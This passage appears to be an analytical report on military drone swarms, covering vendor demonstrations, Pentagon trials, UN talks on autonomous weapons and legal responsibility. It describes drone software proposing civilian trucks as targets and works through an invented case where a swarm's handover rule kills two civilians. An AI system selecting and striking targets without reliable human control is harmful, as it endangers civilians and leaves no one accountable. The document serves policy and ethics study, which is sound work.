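Auterion, an American maker of drone software and hardware, demonstrated its system on a farm in Maryland against a British Cold War tank. Five quadcopters took off and formed a V. The operator zoomed in on an image from the lead drone's camera, picked five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described the demonstration in August 2026, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) carries her article in Ukrainian.

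From then on the drones were in control. Each locked on to its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They crossed the last 200 metres and hit it one after another with chalk charges. Manson mentions no way to stop them once the button was pressed. At 20 metres per second, 200 metres would take 10 seconds, so even with an abort switch, a person who noticed a mistake would have little time to act.

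In the demonstration, one person started five guided attacks at once, but this doesn't show that the drones coordinated during the attack. Each had its own aim point, so five drones operating independently could have made the same five hits. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says its Nemyx software lets drones attack targets in order of priority and take over the target of a drone that is lost. To demonstrate the second capability, Auterion would need to disable a drone in flight and let observers see which drone took over its target.

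Auterion has also tested its drones with live explosives. In January 2026, the Pentagon released a video of Auterion's drones destroying three inflatable tanks in Florida, and the company has since controlled two groups of 11 drones at the same time. The Straits Times suggested that Nemyx's ability to replace lost drones might already be in use in Ukraine. Manson later reported that Auterion's drones there act autonomously but individually. Meier puts the total at 6,000 autonomous strikes, and a Ukrainian military representative would not comment on the figure. Even if it is accurate, those strikes are evidence about single drones, not swarms.

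### When the drones proposed civilian trucks

The Florida strike was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 selected companies. In its trials, a drone may find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander has to confirm the target. Meier says commanders currently check every target the AI picks, though the technology could run the whole process without them.

The check was needed in June 2026, when the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones and some of them proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. The commanders refused the targets. A defence official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they had learned to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

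These were two separate mistakes. Recognising a civilian truck is difficult, but checking whether it is inside the permitted area only takes its position and a map. A simple program could have rejected the pickups before any commander saw them, if their positions were accurate. Manson doesn't say whether such a check was missing or had failed. Manson also doesn't report how many targets commanders approved, so the trial shows that people can catch such errors but not how reliably they do.

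The Pentagon official said no single company could yet do everything required. Radios are hard to set up, and it is difficult to fit enough computing power for AI on an attack drone. The recognition software also needs adapting to each new environment, and this seems to have caused the trouble with the pickups.

### Eight drones in Britain and 96 on Chinese television

The British Army has an experimental swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft. Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of trials with it and that more would follow in 2026 and 2027. BlueBear, a Saab company, and a consortium led by Applied Intuition had each built a version for testing. Dstl names reconnaissance as the main task, and its announcement describes no strikes.

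Dstl is a responsible official source, but outsiders can check little of its account because it doesn't report what the drones send each other, what happens if one drops out, or how often an operator had to step in. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon describes true swarms as groups of robots "commanded as collaborative groups". That definition is about how people give orders, so a central program could satisfy it by sending each drone its own route.

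China's claims are much larger. On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, whose launch vehicle carries 48 drones. One command vehicle can reportedly control 96 drones, enough for two launchers. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes footage in which Atlas identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and sent drones to attack. The drones reportedly also share information and adjust to wind and to each other without waiting for instructions.

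SlashGear points out that all of this comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state. The footage can show a launch and a hit, but not whether an engineer had told the system in advance which vehicle to attack. The figure of 96 drones is a stated capacity, not a number that observers outside China have seen flying together. CCTV compares the operator to one person flying 100 kites on a single string, but doesn't explain whether the operator approves the target or can call off the attack.

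### One operator for a mixed fleet

On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles from different makers. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the Pentagon's claim that the software would reduce the operator's work and give commanders more options. The programme began in January as a competition. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wanted commanders to use plain language to state their desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

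ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports prizes of up to $100 million in a Pentagon competition. Companies go through increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one. Evaluators run live tests and consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends, so none were public in November.

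The software also has to turn a sentence into tasks for particular vehicles, as CommandSwarm does in simulation. An order such as "watch the bridge and stay away from the village" doesn't specify how far away the vehicles must stay. DIU wants operators to understand clearly what the system is doing and why, which would help them notice a misinterpretation before the vehicles acted on it. The vehicles don't need to coordinate among themselves for any of this, since the orchestrator could plan everything centrally, much as OFFSET's dispatcher picked the robots for each tactic.

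### How many of these are swarms

The table lists what is publicly known about the eight systems. "Not reported" means that the answer is not in the published accounts, so a system may well have a stop command that nobody has described.

| System and size | What the machines share | Who picks the target | Control after launch | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde: 2, 4 and 6 bombs | Data over a mesh network | The bombs, under preloaded rules | A ground station can send a new target | AFRL |
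| Gaza 2021: size not reported | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported | An unnamed major, trade press |
| Pasika: "small scale" | Radio messages, contents not reported | The operator | The operator can withhold the strike order | A soldier who uses it, the maker |
| Swarmer: 3 in combat, 25 in tests | Enough to divide up roles | The operator, or drones within a set area | Not reported | The maker, Militarnyi |
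| V2U: size not reported | The sight of the drone ahead | A priority order, author unknown | Not reported | The Economist |
| Auterion: 5 on the farm, 22 in tests | Target assignments, by the maker's account | The operator | None described after the button | A Bloomberg reporter for the farm, the maker for the rest |
| British test bed: 8 drones | Not reported | No strikes described | Not reported | Dstl |
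| Atlas: 96 claimed | Real-time data, as claimed | The system, as claimed | Not reported | Chinese state media |

Only the V2U fits the description of emergent coordination, because each drone responds to what it sees the drone ahead doing. But the designers programmed the drones to queue, and the fault is the only group behaviour that nobody seems to have intended. Golden Horde's bombs agreed on targets by exchanging messages, which is closer to consensus coordination. Swarmer's drones probably do something similar on a small scale.

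A plan made by a person or a central program can explain Pasika, the flights over Gaza and Auterion's farm demonstration. These weren't necessarily planned salvoes, since the drones may have coordinated in ways the accounts leave out. The owners of the British and Chinese systems haven't published enough to classify them. On this evidence, one of the eight cases shows emergent coordination in a weak sense, two show or probably show coordination by message, three can be explained by a plan alone, and two are unknown.

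Analysts disagree about the future of drone swarms but largely agree that they have seen little use in combat so far. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to some extent, but that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. It adds that it would be a mistake to conclude that swarms have no value. Militarnyi also thinks that neither side in the war has used true swarms at scale.

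RUSI and Militarnyi differ over Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with 117 drones that it had hidden deep inside Russia. RUSI calls the attack swarm-like and points to the drones' machine-vision and autopilot software. Militarnyi says the drones did not act as a collective and credits 18 months of planning. Militarnyi's reading seems better, because software that guides each drone to its own target doesn't make the drones a group. If it is right, a planned attack has so far done more damage than any swarm in the table is known to have done.

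Companies have a commercial reason to use the word "swarm" loosely. Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* reports a US order for 4,000 one-way attack drones from Swarm Defense Technologies, which used to supply light shows. The company's "swarm systems" let one operator manage many drones at once. Intel's centrally controlled light show at the Winter Olympics would also count as a swarm by that definition.

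Videos of successful strikes won't settle the matter, for the same reason that nobody could tell Vega and Nowzari's four circles apart by watching them. A buyer could ask for a trial in which somebody disables a drone or moves a target without warning, and for a record of the messages that followed. When the bombs in Golden Horde's failed flight hit the wrong place, AFRL had to explain which step had broken, and we learn more about how the weapons work from that explanation than from Auterion's five hits on a tank.

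## Legal responsibility for what an armed swarm does

The law of armed conflict already applies to armed swarms. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, do everything feasible to check what they are attacking, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. These duties fall on people, because a drone can't be prosecuted. But if a commander sets limits and the drones choose targets within them, it may be unclear who should have checked the targets.

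Campaigners and many governments want rules to keep weapons under "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people have enough influence over an attack to be held responsible for it. Governments have discussed such rules at the United Nations for more than ten years. They broadly accept that humans should keep some control, but they disagree about what this requires and whether the rules should be binding.

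### What governments agreed in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements" of a possible agreement, and adopted them on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that meeting, they include:

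- a description of the weapons that the elements cover
- confirmation that the law of armed conflict applies to them
- a requirement for control and human judgment, with details of how people should exercise it
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The elements are not legally binding, and some governments had wanted much more. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its own interpretation just before the group adopted the report, saying that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't mean constant, direct control of a weapon.

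The convention's members then held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November to early on the 21st. They gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The word "instrument" is deliberately open, and the conference president, Julien Thöni, said that members would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, as Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the members hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

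Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed such negotiations, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Russia had told the September meeting that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. At the same meeting, China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept and Britain asked for one with broad support, but neither called for a binding treaty.

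Campaigners quote several figures for support, which measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. A majority of states can pass a General Assembly resolution but can't adopt a rule under the convention.

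### The American rule on human judgment

The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the risks.

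Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

It isn't obvious which label a swarm should have. The directive's examples of a target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft detected it, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack, and whether the commander is responsible for any attack that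 breaks the law.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole process from detecting a target to striking it. That would suit swarms, because the drones may make the important decisions in messages to each other before any of them attacks.

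Another Pentagon document describes looser supervision. Targeting doctrine from April 2026, seen by Bloomberg, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the doctrine describes a possible future, not current practice.

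### Duties that fit one weapon better than twenty

A whole swarm may count as one weapon system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' December draft, defines a system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Twenty drones that share targets would seem to fit this definition. The draft also includes limits on targets, time, area and the number of engagements, and provisions for deactivating a weapon. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists later versions from June, July and September 2026, so the adopted wording may differ.

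Treating the swarm as one system still leaves open how twenty separate machines should carry out each duty.

| Duty | One weapon, one target | Twenty drones that exchange targets |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the target is military | Whoever selects the target can check it | One drone may check the target and another attack it |
| Limit the number of attacks | The weapon counts its own | The drones need a joint count, which can go wrong if they lose contact |
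| Call off an attack | One order goes to one weapon | The order has to reach whichever drone now has the target |
| Understand the likely effects | Test the weapon | Test the group at its full size, including what happens when drones are lost |
| Keep a chain of command | Orders pass from people to the weapon | Drones also give each other tasks |

Limits on area and time carry over well to swarms, because a drone with a clock and an accurate position can check both without communicating with other drones. The chain of command is harder to apply. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement the campaign made at the March 2026 talks, reports that the December 2025 draft referred to a "chain of human command and control" and stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Under that wording a person must be responsible, but it doesn't help to identify the person when a drone's last instruction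 came from another drone.

### A launcher, a lorry and a lost drone

Suppose a commander orders twenty attack drones to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers in an industrial district, 2 kilometres by 3, between 14:00 and 14:30. The drones share out targets by radio and follow three local rules:

- Attack a newly found object only if the recognition software is at least 90% confident that it is a launcher.
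- If a drone is lost, the nearest free drone takes over its target.
- For a target taken over in this way, 60% confidence is enough, because another drone has already confirmed it and the second view may be worse.

The mission then goes as follows:

1. At 14:06, drone 7 finds a launcher beside a warehouse, with 95% confidence, and claims it.
2. At 14:07, enemy fire destroys drone 7. Drone 12 takes over the target from 3 kilometres away.
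3. At 14:08, the launcher drives off, and a lorry carrying gas cylinders parks in its place.
4. At about 14:10, drone 12 arrives. The software is 65% confident that the lorry is a launcher, so drone 12 attacks, killing the driver and a warehouse worker.

Drone 12 had the target's location and type, but it had no picture of the launcher and no record of when drone 7 had detected it. Every drone followed its rules. A test with a single drone could not have exposed the fault, because a drone on its own never attacks below 90%, so the test would have had to include two drones, one loss and a target that moved.

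The example is invented, but software may already have made a similar choice. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes an investigation into a Russian strike that killed three civilians in July 2026. Operators reportedly directed a drone to a petrol station, where its software picked what to hit.

### What each person knew and could change

| Who | What they knew | What they could change before launch | What they could change after launch |
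|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The area, the time limit and the target type, but not the 60% rule | Set a smaller area, require approval for each target, or ask what happens when a drone is lost | Order an abort |
| Operator | That drone 12 had taken over a target, from one line on the screen | Very little | Abort, within about two and a half minutes |
| Developer | Both confidence levels and what drones tell each other when one takes over | Raise the 60% level, pass on the picture and time, or test with moving targets | Nothing |
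| State | Which tests it had asked for and their results | Demand tests of the whole swarm, or refuse to buy it | Investigate, pay compensation or withdraw the swarm |

The developer was in the best position to foresee the accident but could do nothing about it once the drones took off. The operator could still intervene then, but was poorly placed to foresee the accident. The operator had two and a half minutes to press a button. If each of the remaining 19 drones sent one message a minute, the operator would receive one about every three seconds, and a message that drone 12 had taken over a target would look like good news.

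The commander's responsibility is harder to judge. A commander who had asked how the drones replace losses might have learned about the 60% rule and insisted on 90%. Whether it was careless not to ask depends on what the army had taught its commanders about swarms, and the state decided what they were taught.

### Is anyone responsible?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) notes that we normally hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. It argues that a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control to be responsible for what the machine does, and nobody else can be held responsible instead.

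Robert Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He considers whether to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and it would be unfair to blame them for choices they could not predict. It would also be unfair to blame the commander if the machine really does choose its own targets. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful way. Sparrow believes that fighting a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

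The lorry example has no such gap. The drones don't learn, engineers wrote both confidence levels, and a fairly simple test would have revealed the problem, so this looks more like negligence. But suppose the drones' controller was an evolved neural network like EvoStick's, and the developers had tested thousands of realistic missions, with losses and moving targets, without this combination of events ever causing a wrong strike. Matthias's argument would then be much stronger, even though the drones still wouldn't learn during the mission, because interactions between drones can make a swarm unpredictable in the same way as learning does.

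The usual reply is that a person always decides to use the weapon. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that humans remain accountable for how they program and deploy autonomous weapons, even if nobody controls the particular attack. On this view, a commander can be accountable for a drone's mistake without having foreseen it. Launching a swarm without good reason to think it can tell a launcher from a lorry would be wrong even if it hit only launchers.

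This answers Sparrow in the case of a reckless launch, but not when everybody took reasonable care and people died anyway. Criminal law is also a poor fit for carelessness. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander or engineer who simply overlooked something would rarely be guilty of a war crime. Command responsibility can make commanders guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. But it applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, which a drone can't do.

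State responsibility avoids some of these problems. A state answers for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, whether or not a court convicts anybody. But an honest, reasonable mistake during a lawful attack may not be a violation, and the lorry driver's family might then have no legal claim. The state is still the best candidate to hold responsible because it can pay voluntarily, change the weapon and order an investigation, although it would often be investigating itself.

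In practice, people may blame the operator because the operator had the abort button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

The risk would grow if armies adopted systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. Blaming an operator for missing a mistake would be fair only if most trained operators would have noticed it on the same screen in the same time. An army can test that before a mission by planting mistakes in simulated missions. The commander at Fort Campbell became overloaded while trying to get robots to accept orders, which suggests such tests should include failing equipment as well as calm conditions.

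### Human reasons and human understanding

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that other people may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

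"The system" includes the people and their procedures as well as the machines. This makes the account useful for swarms, because tracking is about how the whole group responds to events and doesn't require a person to approve each step.

The swarm in the example fails the tracking condition. The commander's reason to attack was the launcher, and the obvious reason to hold back was the presence of civilians. After drone 7 was lost, the swarm's behaviour depended on an old location and a weak match. The launcher's departure should have stopped the attack but did not. Requiring drone 12 to reach 90% confidence again would have prevented this attack without any extra supervision. An operator who approved every target within three seconds probably would not have prevented it, so human approval of every strike does not guarantee meaningful human control.

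Tracing is less clear-cut. Suppose one engineer chose the confidence levels, another wrote the rule for replacing lost drones, and each understood half of the problem. Their manager could have combined what they knew, so on a generous reading somebody was "in a position to understand". On a stricter reading, that person must also have had the job of studying the whole swarm, enough time to do it and the power to stop the launch. The stricter reading seems better, because some senior manager almost always has access to all the documents, so tracing would exclude hardly anything on the generous one.

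The UN elements are similarly ambiguous. The chair summarised them as requiring that people be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects, but he didn't specify which people. A state could settle this in its own procedures by naming one person who must watch tests of the complete swarm, including tests with lost robots and moving targets, and sign to confirm that they understand the results.

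The two conditions don't define how reliable a swarm has to be, or what an engineer should do when a commander's reasons conflict with a designer's. Somebody still has to turn them into a specification with numbers that a tester can check.

### Limits that hold when the radio fails

Governments already discuss limits on area, time and target type, and these matter more for a swarm than for a single drone. Suppose the recognition software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. A single drone that looks at 50 civilian vehicles has about a 5% chance of making at least one mistake. If twenty drones each look at the same 50 vehicles, they look 1,000 times in total, and the chance of at least one mistake is

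$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

This calculation assumes that every look is independent. In practice, several drones may misidentify the same strange-looking lorry while none misidentify an ordinary one, so the real figure would probably be lower. But a commander who knew only the one-in-1,000 figure would greatly underestimate the risk. If halving the area also halved the number of vehicles, the chance would fall to about 39%.

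The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting all others to attacking "military objectives by nature". A rocket launcher is military by nature, while a civilian lorry becomes a lawful target only because of how an army uses it. Under the proposal, drones would not have to assess how people are using an object. It wouldn't have saved the lorry driver, because the order was already limited to launchers and the software misidentified the lorry as one.

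A swarm can easily exceed a limit on attacks by accident. Suppose it is allowed five. After three, it splits into two groups that lose contact. Each group calculates that two attacks remain, so the total could reach seven. A designer could prevent this by giving five drones a permit for one attack each before launch and letting the others only search. A drone could pass its permit to another, provided it deleted its own copy first. If the message transferring the permit got lost, the swarm would make one attack too few, which is safer than making one too many.

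Abort orders have the opposite problem, because they have to reach every drone. At the loss rate of Phillips and colleagues' radios, each drone has about a 1% chance of missing an order that the operator sends five times. With twenty drones, there is about a 19% chance that at least one, possibly drone 12, misses all five transmissions.

The designer could instead let a drone attack only if it had received a "continue" signal within the last ten seconds, so that losing contact would stop the attack. But an enemy could then stop the swarm by jamming the signal, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones. As a compromise, the designer could require the signal only for riskier attacks, such as those on targets that another drone found. This would have given the operator a second chance to stop drone 12, while still letting drones attack targets they had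 confirmed themselves.

### Reviewing and recording a swarm

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would break the law. The United States hasn't joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. It is hard to decide when a swarm counts as a new weapon. Twenty drones may behave differently from ten, and a software update may change how they share targets without changing how any of them looks.

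Reviewers are under pressure to work faster. In a September 2026 memo, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of reviewers receiving the necessary information. He also forbade repeated safety reviews of the same system for the same use unless a "material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover attack swarms. If the Pentagon applied the same approach to them, it would make sense to count a larger swarm, a different rule for replacing losses or new recognition software as a material change.

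Lawyers also depend on tests that other people chose to run. As with the cloakroom robots, ruling out even a 1% failure rate would take about 300 runs without a failure. Few buyers will pay for that many runs with real drones, so most of the evidence would come from simulation. A state has the most influence while it is buying the weapon. A briefing by the research institute SIPRI, which UNODA lists among the events at the March 2026 talks, describes procurement as the stage when states specify how people and machines will interact.

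After the lorry strike, an investigator would want to know what drone 7 had seen and when, what it had passed on, and which confidence level drone 12 had applied. Both drones' logs would have been lost, one when the enemy shot the drone down and the other when the drone hit the lorry. Each drone therefore needs to send its records to others while it is still flying. If each of twenty drones sends a 200-byte record every ten seconds, they produce about 720 kilobytes in half an hour, which is little enough for every drone to store the full set. Pictures take up much more space, so the drones might send them only for objects they intend to attack.

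If drone 12 sends its last record once to three other drones, radio losses leave about a 6% chance that none of them receives it. Any that do receive it may destroy themselves in later attacks, so at least one drone should carry no explosives and return with the records.

It isn't clear how far a future UN instrument would require any of this. In January 2026, some participants in the talks noted that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A state can require logs before any treaty does. The logs should also record what the operator's screen displayed and how quickly the messages arrived. Without those records, an investigator may find only that the operator had an abort button and didn't use it.
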